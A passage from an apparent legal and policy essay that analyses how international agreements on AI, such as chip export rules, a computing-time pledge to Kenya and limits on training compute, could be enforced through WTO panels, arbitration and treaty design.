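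This time the affected countries could have cited treaty duties. Chips are goods, and WTO members have agreed, with some exceptions, not to restrict exports to one another through licences or similar measures. They have also agreed not to favour one member over another when applying their export rules. Malaysia could reasonably argue that a licence requirement for five named countries breaks both promises. Unlike the claimant in a disarmament case, it would not need to prove bad faith in negotiations.

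The United States would rely on the WTO's security exception, which covers action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether such circumstances existed. The United States rejects that view. It could also block a ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019. China's 2022 WTO complaint about earlier American chip controls has not led to a ruling.

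Singapore could also bring a claim under its free trade agreement with the United States, in force since 2004, which has similar rules on export restrictions and its own arbitration panels that do not depend on the WTO. But Singapore would probably lose, because the agreement's security exception also lets each government take measures "it considers necessary" and does not list the circumstances in which it may do so.

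Finally, Malaysia could argue that an American order governing how a Malaysian company uses the chips in machines it owns in Johor violates international law. European governments made the same objection in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies, including subsidiaries and licensees of American firms, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. A Dutch court ordered one subsidiary to deliver its goods anyway, and the United States lifted the controls that November after negotiating with its allies. The United States would have a stronger case than in 1982 if the machines in Johor came directly from America under a licence with conditions.

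None of the five governments appears to have made a legal claim in the first weeks. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Singapore was discussing the details with American officials and Indonesia was reviewing the rule. A Thai vice-minister said her country was "prepared" for it and did not want to become a route for chips bound for China.

Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that he would accept a condition that American companies' chips made in Malaysia go only to the United States, but not a similar limit on Chinese or other foreign companies. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry. He also mentioned a $15 billion investment by Google. A government with that much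 at stake may prefer not to sue even if it thinks it would win. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing also left their larger dispute over chips and export controls unresolved in Shenzhen.

### Whether the promises should bind

Many scholars think governments are right to keep AI agreements flexible. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that non-binding or loosely worded international agreements are easier to conclude and let states learn when they are unsure what they will need. States face this uncertainty with AI. Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in 2024 that strengthening the existing, overlapping institutions was more realistic than creating a powerful new one, partly because the leading states compete with each other.

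In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international agreement on AI "red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The understanding that Bessent described falls far short of that. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention under which states would first accept general duties and then add detailed protocols. Other researchers and campaigners have drafted whole treaties, but no AI-leading state has adopted one.

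The speed of AI development is the best reason for caution, since a limit based on 760 old chips may soon be outdated. But it is a weaker objection to binding promises in general. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by a qualified majority, and the change binds all of them without a new treaty. Governments could update a limit on chips in the same way.

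The United States has little reason to give up its freedom to act. It changed the terms of access to chips repeatedly between January 2025 and November 2026, and the affected countries mostly responded by asking for better terms. But Abbott and Snidal noted that binding commitments are more credible, and that may be the stronger argument here. A country deciding whether to spend billions on data centres that need American chips has good reason to pay more, or accept more inspections, for a promise that the United States cannot withdraw by letter.

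## An AI pledge drafted for a court and tested against the cases

A state that leads in AI could promise to share it, using the language of Article VI, or it could promise a fixed amount by a fixed date and agree to arbitration. The two texts below illustrate these options, with the United States holding the technology and Kenya seeking access to it.

Version A reads: "Each of the Parties undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures relating to sharing the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence at an early date."

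Version B has five clauses:

1. By 31 December each year, the United States shall provide Kenya with 8.76 million H100-equivalent hours of computing time, the output of 1,000 H100 chips running all year.
2. An independent technical body shall certify by 31 January how many hours Kenya received.
3. If Kenya gives written notice of a shortfall and talks do not settle it within 90 days, Kenya may start binding arbitration. An outside official appoints an arbitrator for any party that refuses to choose one.
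4. No party may make reservations, which are exceptions that a state attaches when it joins a treaty.
5. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it still owes everything that fell due before its withdrawal took effect.

The unit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would limit AI development. Because the unit measures raw speed, the United States could fill the quota with fewer, newer chips.

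Version B could promise access to AI models instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a joint AI project among allied states, describes two ways to provide it. Users can connect directly to the model, or the project can transfer the model to a licensed organisation in a participating country, which then serves users. Direct connection would leave Kenya exposed to a shutdown like the one in June 2026, while a transfer would give Kenya a valuable model to protect from theft. Either way, access is harder to measure than computing time, and the treaty would have to specify which model, since an old one may be worth little.

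### The seven questions

| Question | Version A | Version B | Cases that point to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Kenya needs American agreement to any lawsuit | The United States consents by joining | The six Marshall Islands applications that went no further; The Gambia v. Myanmar |
| Existing dispute | A speech at a conference is not enough | Written notice and 90 days of talks establish one | Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom; The Gambia v. Myanmar |
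| Standing | Probable, if the promise protects a common interest | Clear, because the treaty promises Kenya its own hours | Belgium v. Senegal; North Macedonia v. Greece |
| Absent third states | A problem if the United States blames China for stalled talks | Little problem, because the United States can deliver alone | Tomka's opinion in the Indian case; North Macedonia v. Greece |
| Standard | Refusing to talk is a breach, but years of fruitless talks are not | A number of hours and a date | North Macedonia v. Greece; the French nuclear tests cases |
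| Remedy | Probably only a declaration | Money for the missing hours | North Macedonia v. Greece; Iran's case over frozen assets |
| Compliance | Political pressure | A binding award that Kenya may be unable to collect | Nicaragua v. United States |

Version A would leave Kenya roughly where the Marshall Islands stood in 2014. Even if the United States agreed to appear in court, it could defend itself by showing that it had attended talks and been somewhat flexible. Kenya could cite the International Court of Justice's 1996 reading of Article VI, but the United States would answer that it cannot conclude a treaty alone.

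The clauses in Version B address particular failures in the earlier cases. The ban on reservations stops any party from opting out of arbitration, as Bangladesh did with the Genocide Convention's compromissory clause. The withdrawal clause stops a state that receives a complaint from withdrawing its consent before the other side can sue.

Suppose the United States delivers nothing in 2030. Kenya sends its notice on 1 February 2031, and the United States announces its withdrawal the next day. Kenya can start arbitration on 2 May 2031, nine months before the withdrawal takes effect. The United States still owes the delivery due on 31 December 2031. Twelve months' notice always covers one more delivery date, but six months' notice might not.

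At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the missing computing time would be worth about $17.5 million. An arbitrator could award that sum without supervising a data centre or telling American officials how to negotiate. The amount is small for the United States, which makes the promise easier to accept, though Congress would still have to provide the money.

Version B is weakest on compliance. The Security Council's role in enforcing ICJ judgments does not extend to arbitral awards, and the United States could veto a resolution anyway. Kenya could ask courts in other countries to seize American assets, but state immunity protects most government property abroad, including embassies and military equipment. An award against a state is therefore much harder to collect than one against a vaccine company.

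### Why a limit on AI is harder to enforce

Suppose the treaty also banned using more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, to train any AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets this limit, which is as exact as Version B's delivery clause.

A limit on computing would be harder to check than a promised delivery, because a state that exceeds the limit will try to hide it, while the Kenyan engineers waiting for a delivery will know if it doesn't arrive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification methods, explains that an agreement can set its threshold in total operations or in processing speed, but must also specify which chips inspectors will track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools many proposals depend on, such as meters built into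 chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance.

Better inspection would not solve the legal problem. If Kenya proved that the United States had exceeded the limit, the United States could reply that China had exceeded it first, and that a breach by one major power changes every party's position so much that the others may suspend the treaty. That is a respectable argument under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. The arbitrators would then have to decide whether China broke the treaty, even though China would not be a party to the case. The Monetary Gold rule could prevent them from ruling.

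Drafters could reduce this problem by letting the United States bring China into the case. All the parties would have consented to arbitration in advance, so the tribunal could hear both states, which the ICJ could not do with the nuclear powers. But the tribunal could not bring in a state that had never joined the treaty. An order to one country also would not help much if its rivals continued training larger models, because a limit on AI is an interdependent obligation, like disarmament.

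A state can keep the delivery promise even if its rivals break theirs. If China failed to deliver computing time to Kenya, the United States could still deliver its own share at the same cost.

Withdrawal also has different effects on the two promises. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that a state might want to leave if a country outside the agreement caught up. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. This short period protects the leading states from being overtaken. The 2025 draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, which protects everyone else from a sudden race, and the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

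Few arbitrations between states finish in four months, so a state could be free to exceed the limit before any ruling. It would still have committed its earlier breach, but money could hardly repair the damage if the limit existed to prevent a catastrophe. Under Version B, a state that withdraws simply owes a debt.

If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, a state might rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely case is a rival outside the agreement catching up. This seems doubtful, because Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a limit on AI would foresee that one. In 1997 the ICJ rejected a similar plea from Hungary over a dam project on the Danube, saying that such pleas should succeed only in exceptional cases.

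### How a security exception could empty Version B

The United States would probably insist on an exception for national security. Its effect depends on who decides whether the exception applies.

A reviewable exception allows measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests, and a tribunal can decide whether a measure was necessary. The ICJ applied wording like this against the United States in Nicaragua's case. A self-judging exception allows any action that a state "considers necessary", which leaves most of the decision to the state. The state must still act in good faith, as the ICJ held in 2008 in Djibouti's case against France, but bad faith is hard to prove if the government keeps its reasons secret.

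The WTO's security exception for trade in goods, Article XXI, combines a member's own judgment with set conditions. A member may take action that it "considers necessary", but only if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment, or is taken in a war or "other emergency in international relations".

A WTO panel first interpreted this article after Russia restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, argued that the matter was not justiciable. In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected both arguments. It said that a state could not use the exception as "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". It divided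 the decision as follows:

1. The panel decides for itself whether one of the listed circumstances exists.
2. The state generally defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and may not simply relabel a trade interest.
3. The panel checks whether the measure has at least a plausible connection with those interests.
4. The state decides whether the measure is necessary.

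Russia won because the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict and the restrictions plausibly related to security on the border. The panel added that a state must explain its interests in more detail when the emergency is further from war.

Later panels showed that a state could also lose. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes a 2020 case in which Saudi Arabia refused to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari television. The panel accepted that there was an emergency but found no plausible connection between protecting the pirate and fighting terrorism. In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States over steel and aluminium tariffs and over a rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry a "China" label. They found neither situation was a sufficiently grave emergency. The Hong Kong panel required a breakdown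 or near-breakdown in international relations.

These rulings suggest how a tribunal would treat Version B if that version borrowed the WTO's wording. If the United States stopped delivering computing time because it suspected that Chinese companies were using Kenya's share, it would struggle to show an emergency under the 2022 standard. It would have a better chance with the heading on military supplies, although no panel has applied that heading to export controls. Jaffe expects this to be the easier American defence of controls on chip sales to China, partly because of reports that the Chinese military has obtained commercial chips despite the controls. He cites a test proposed by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive they are and whether there is military tension.

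Kenya could answer each point with evidence, such as records of who used the computing time. But if the United States needed to show only a plausible connection, it would often win. With a fully self-judging exception, Version B would promise 8.76 million hours a year unless the United States decided otherwise, and the arbitration clause would be worth very little.

The United States wants the WTO to treat the whole of Article XXI as self-judging. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026), it asked the other members to adopt an official interpretation to that effect. A panel would then merely "note the invocation" of the exception, according to the passage reproduced in the blog post *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The United States argues that litigation is "futile" because no government will abandon a measure it considers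 essential to its security.

Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, objects that such a rule would protect American industrial policy, but most developing countries could not use it to protect their own. Version B would have the same inequality, because Kenya has much less to withhold from the United States on security grounds.

The blog post also describes an idea from the Biden administration that could rescue the promise. In December 2024 the United States suggested that a country harmed by a security measure should be able to seek a "rebalancing" of trade terms without anyone reviewing the security decision. Version B could similarly let the United States suspend deliveries for security reasons without explaining itself, but require it to pay Kenya the market price of the missing hours.

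That would avoid an argument over secrets. WTO rules let a member withhold information if disclosing it would harm its security, as *The National Security Exception at the WTO* explains, so a tribunal may never see the evidence it needs. If the United States had to pay either way, the tribunal would need only the delivery record. Money would be a poor substitute if nobody else would sell Kenya the computing time. But if China would sell it, the United States would have a reason to resume deliveries.

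### Choosing a forum

| Forum | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ, under a compromissory clause | A binding judgment, with possible recourse to the Security Council | Cases can take many years |
| Arbitration | A binding award | A state may refuse to pay, and no permanent body follows up |
| A panel set up by the treaty | A binding ruling, if the treaty provides for it | A party may block appointments |
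| ICJ advisory opinion, requested by the treaty's governing body | Authoritative advice | The body needs permission to ask, and the Court awards no compensation |

The ICJ's rulings carry the most authority, and it can issue interim orders within weeks. But The Gambia waited seven years for its final judgment, and a year's supply of computing power would have ended long before then. Arbitration suits Version B better because the parties can choose at least one arbitrator who understands data centres, and the tribunal can hear confidential evidence in private. Arbitration can also be slow, as the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal's unfinished case from 1996 shows, so the treaty should set a deadline for the award.

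A permanent panel would gain experience and give more consistent rulings, but a state can disable one. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body and then appealed the 2022 rulings to it, which left the rulings without legal effect. According to *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, a case note on the Hong Kong dispute, the appeal may be self-contradictory, since the United States had itself paralysed the Appellate Body. A new treaty could prevent such blocking by requiring that panel members be chosen by majority vote and stay in office until their successors arrive.

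An advisory opinion is the most useful option for a limit on AI development. There is no defendant, so the Court could explain what the limit requires without the consent of every powerful state. However, only UN bodies can request one, so a new AI body outside the UN would have to persuade the General Assembly to ask on its behalf.

Parties can agree in advance to treat an ICJ advisory opinion as decisive, as they did in the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. The ICJ has given opinions under that clause. An AI treaty could copy the clause, though a state that refuses ordinary lawsuits would probably refuse this as well.

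*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses none of these forums. A state accused of breaking the agreement must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. These deadlines suit a fast-moving technology much better than a lawsuit does. But if this process does not settle the matter, an Executive Council decides by consensus. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself, and Kenya would have no vote.

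### Deposits, stages and conditions

Because Kenya might win an award and still not be paid, the treaty could require the United States to deposit the market price of the year's computing time with a bank in a neutral country each January. At the illustrative price, the deposit would be about $17.5 million. The bank would return the money as the technical body certified deliveries and pay Kenya for any shortfall, so Kenya would not have to find American assets to seize.

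The Claims Tribunal that Iran and the United States created in 1981 is a good precedent. The two countries put $1 billion of Iranian money in an account in the Netherlands to pay successful American claimants, and Iran agreed to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid many awards, but Iran let the balance fall below the minimum in the 1990s, and the tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran was in breach. A deposit therefore guarantees payment only up to the amount already in the account, so Version B should require each year's deposit before the deliveries begin.

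A deposit can hold chips but not computing time, because unused hours are lost. If the United States placed 1,000 chips in Kenya, it could not take them back just by sending a letter, though Kenya would still depend on foreign companies for repairs and software.

The parties could also exchange smaller amounts more often. Suppose Kenya had promised to let inspectors into its data centres in return for the computing time. The United States could deliver a quarter of the hours every three months, with an inspection before each new delivery. If either side stopped, the other would lose at most about three months' benefit. The ozone fund similarly used yearly instalments. Iran, by contrast, received most of its sanctions relief only after taking steps that it could not easily reverse.

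The treaty could also make Kenya's duties conditional on deliveries, as the ozone and climate treaties do for developing countries. Negotiators would have to choose carefully which duties to make conditional, because if a missed delivery released Kenya from a safety rule, Kenya's only response would be to make AI more dangerous for everyone, including Kenyans. A better treaty would let Kenya suspend a tariff concession or a payment to an American company. This would work only if the United States cared about the loss, so recipients would do better to suspend their concessions together.

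### Whether the promise should stay political

The most serious objection to Version B is that powerful states may refuse to sign it. The United States and Britain retreated from the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction after small states sued them. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above verifiability in designing an agreement to limit AI, and argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. In Finke's scenario, the great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a treaty may achieve more if it drops the court and the great powers join than if it keeps the court and they refuse.

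This argument is convincing for a limit on AI development. An agreement without the United States or China would limit very little, and arbitrators would struggle anyway with obligations that depend on each other. Losing either country over an arbitration clause would be a mistake.

It is less convincing for deliveries. Negotiators could put Version B in a separate protocol, so a state could accept the limit without accepting arbitration over computing time. A country that refused to share could stay out without preventing others from sharing. The United States might join if it wanted something in return, such as inspections in Kenya or a large market for its companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that benefit-sharing could attract states that do not lead in AI, and perhaps leading states that want to increase their market share. It also cites research finding that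 treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This finding is encouraging for Version B, but governments may be more willing to accept enforcement where they already intend to comply.

Reputation also enforces a pledge better when someone impartial has established the facts. If Kenya accused the United States of failing to deliver, most governments would hear two conflicting accounts and believe whichever suited them. An arbitral finding would make it harder for the United States to deny the breach.

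Another objection is that judges do not understand AI well enough. They might have to decide whether a model is dangerous, or whether a new training method evades a limit, without evidence that companies and intelligence agencies refuse to disclose. By the time they had learned enough, the technology might have changed. Arbitrators could appoint experts, but the experts may disagree about the risks.

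Version B mostly avoids these questions because it depends only on how many hours of computing time Kenya received. The certifying body could check that from usage logs and test programs. The objection returns if the United States says it withheld computing time for safety reasons and the treaty requires a tribunal to review that judgement. This is another reason to let a supplier suspend deliveries and pay for them, rather than argue about whether the danger is real.

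Finally, a government that loses may turn against the treaty, so a recipient that wins its case might lose the system that gave it the right to sue. After the Hong Kong ruling, the United States said that it would not remove the labelling rule or "cede our judgment" on essential security (Hürriyet Daily News, *WTO rejects US 'Made in China' labeling on Hong Kong goods*). Dennis Shea, a former American ambassador to the WTO, told Congress in 2024, while discussing the organisation's lack of progress, that the panels' decisions on security had "set the WTO back further" (Shea 2024).

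The timing weakens this example. The Appellate Body stopped working three years before the United States lost its first security cases, so those defeats cannot have caused the paralysis. According to *Arrested Norm Development*, the backlash arose more broadly because WTO members had never used their power to adopt official interpretations of the rules. This left the adjudicators to develop the law, and the United States came to think the adjudicators had gone too far. A treaty that specifies hours and dates would give arbitrators much less law to develop. Its parties could also meet every year and vote by majority to correct a ruling for future cases.

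A promise can be discredited even if no court can rule on it. The Iran nuclear deal had no court, yet Iran lost most of the deal's benefits when the United States left. If the United States ignored an award under Version B, Kenya could lawfully suspend trade concessions of similar value. Unlike Iran, it would have an independent finding of breach to justify its response.
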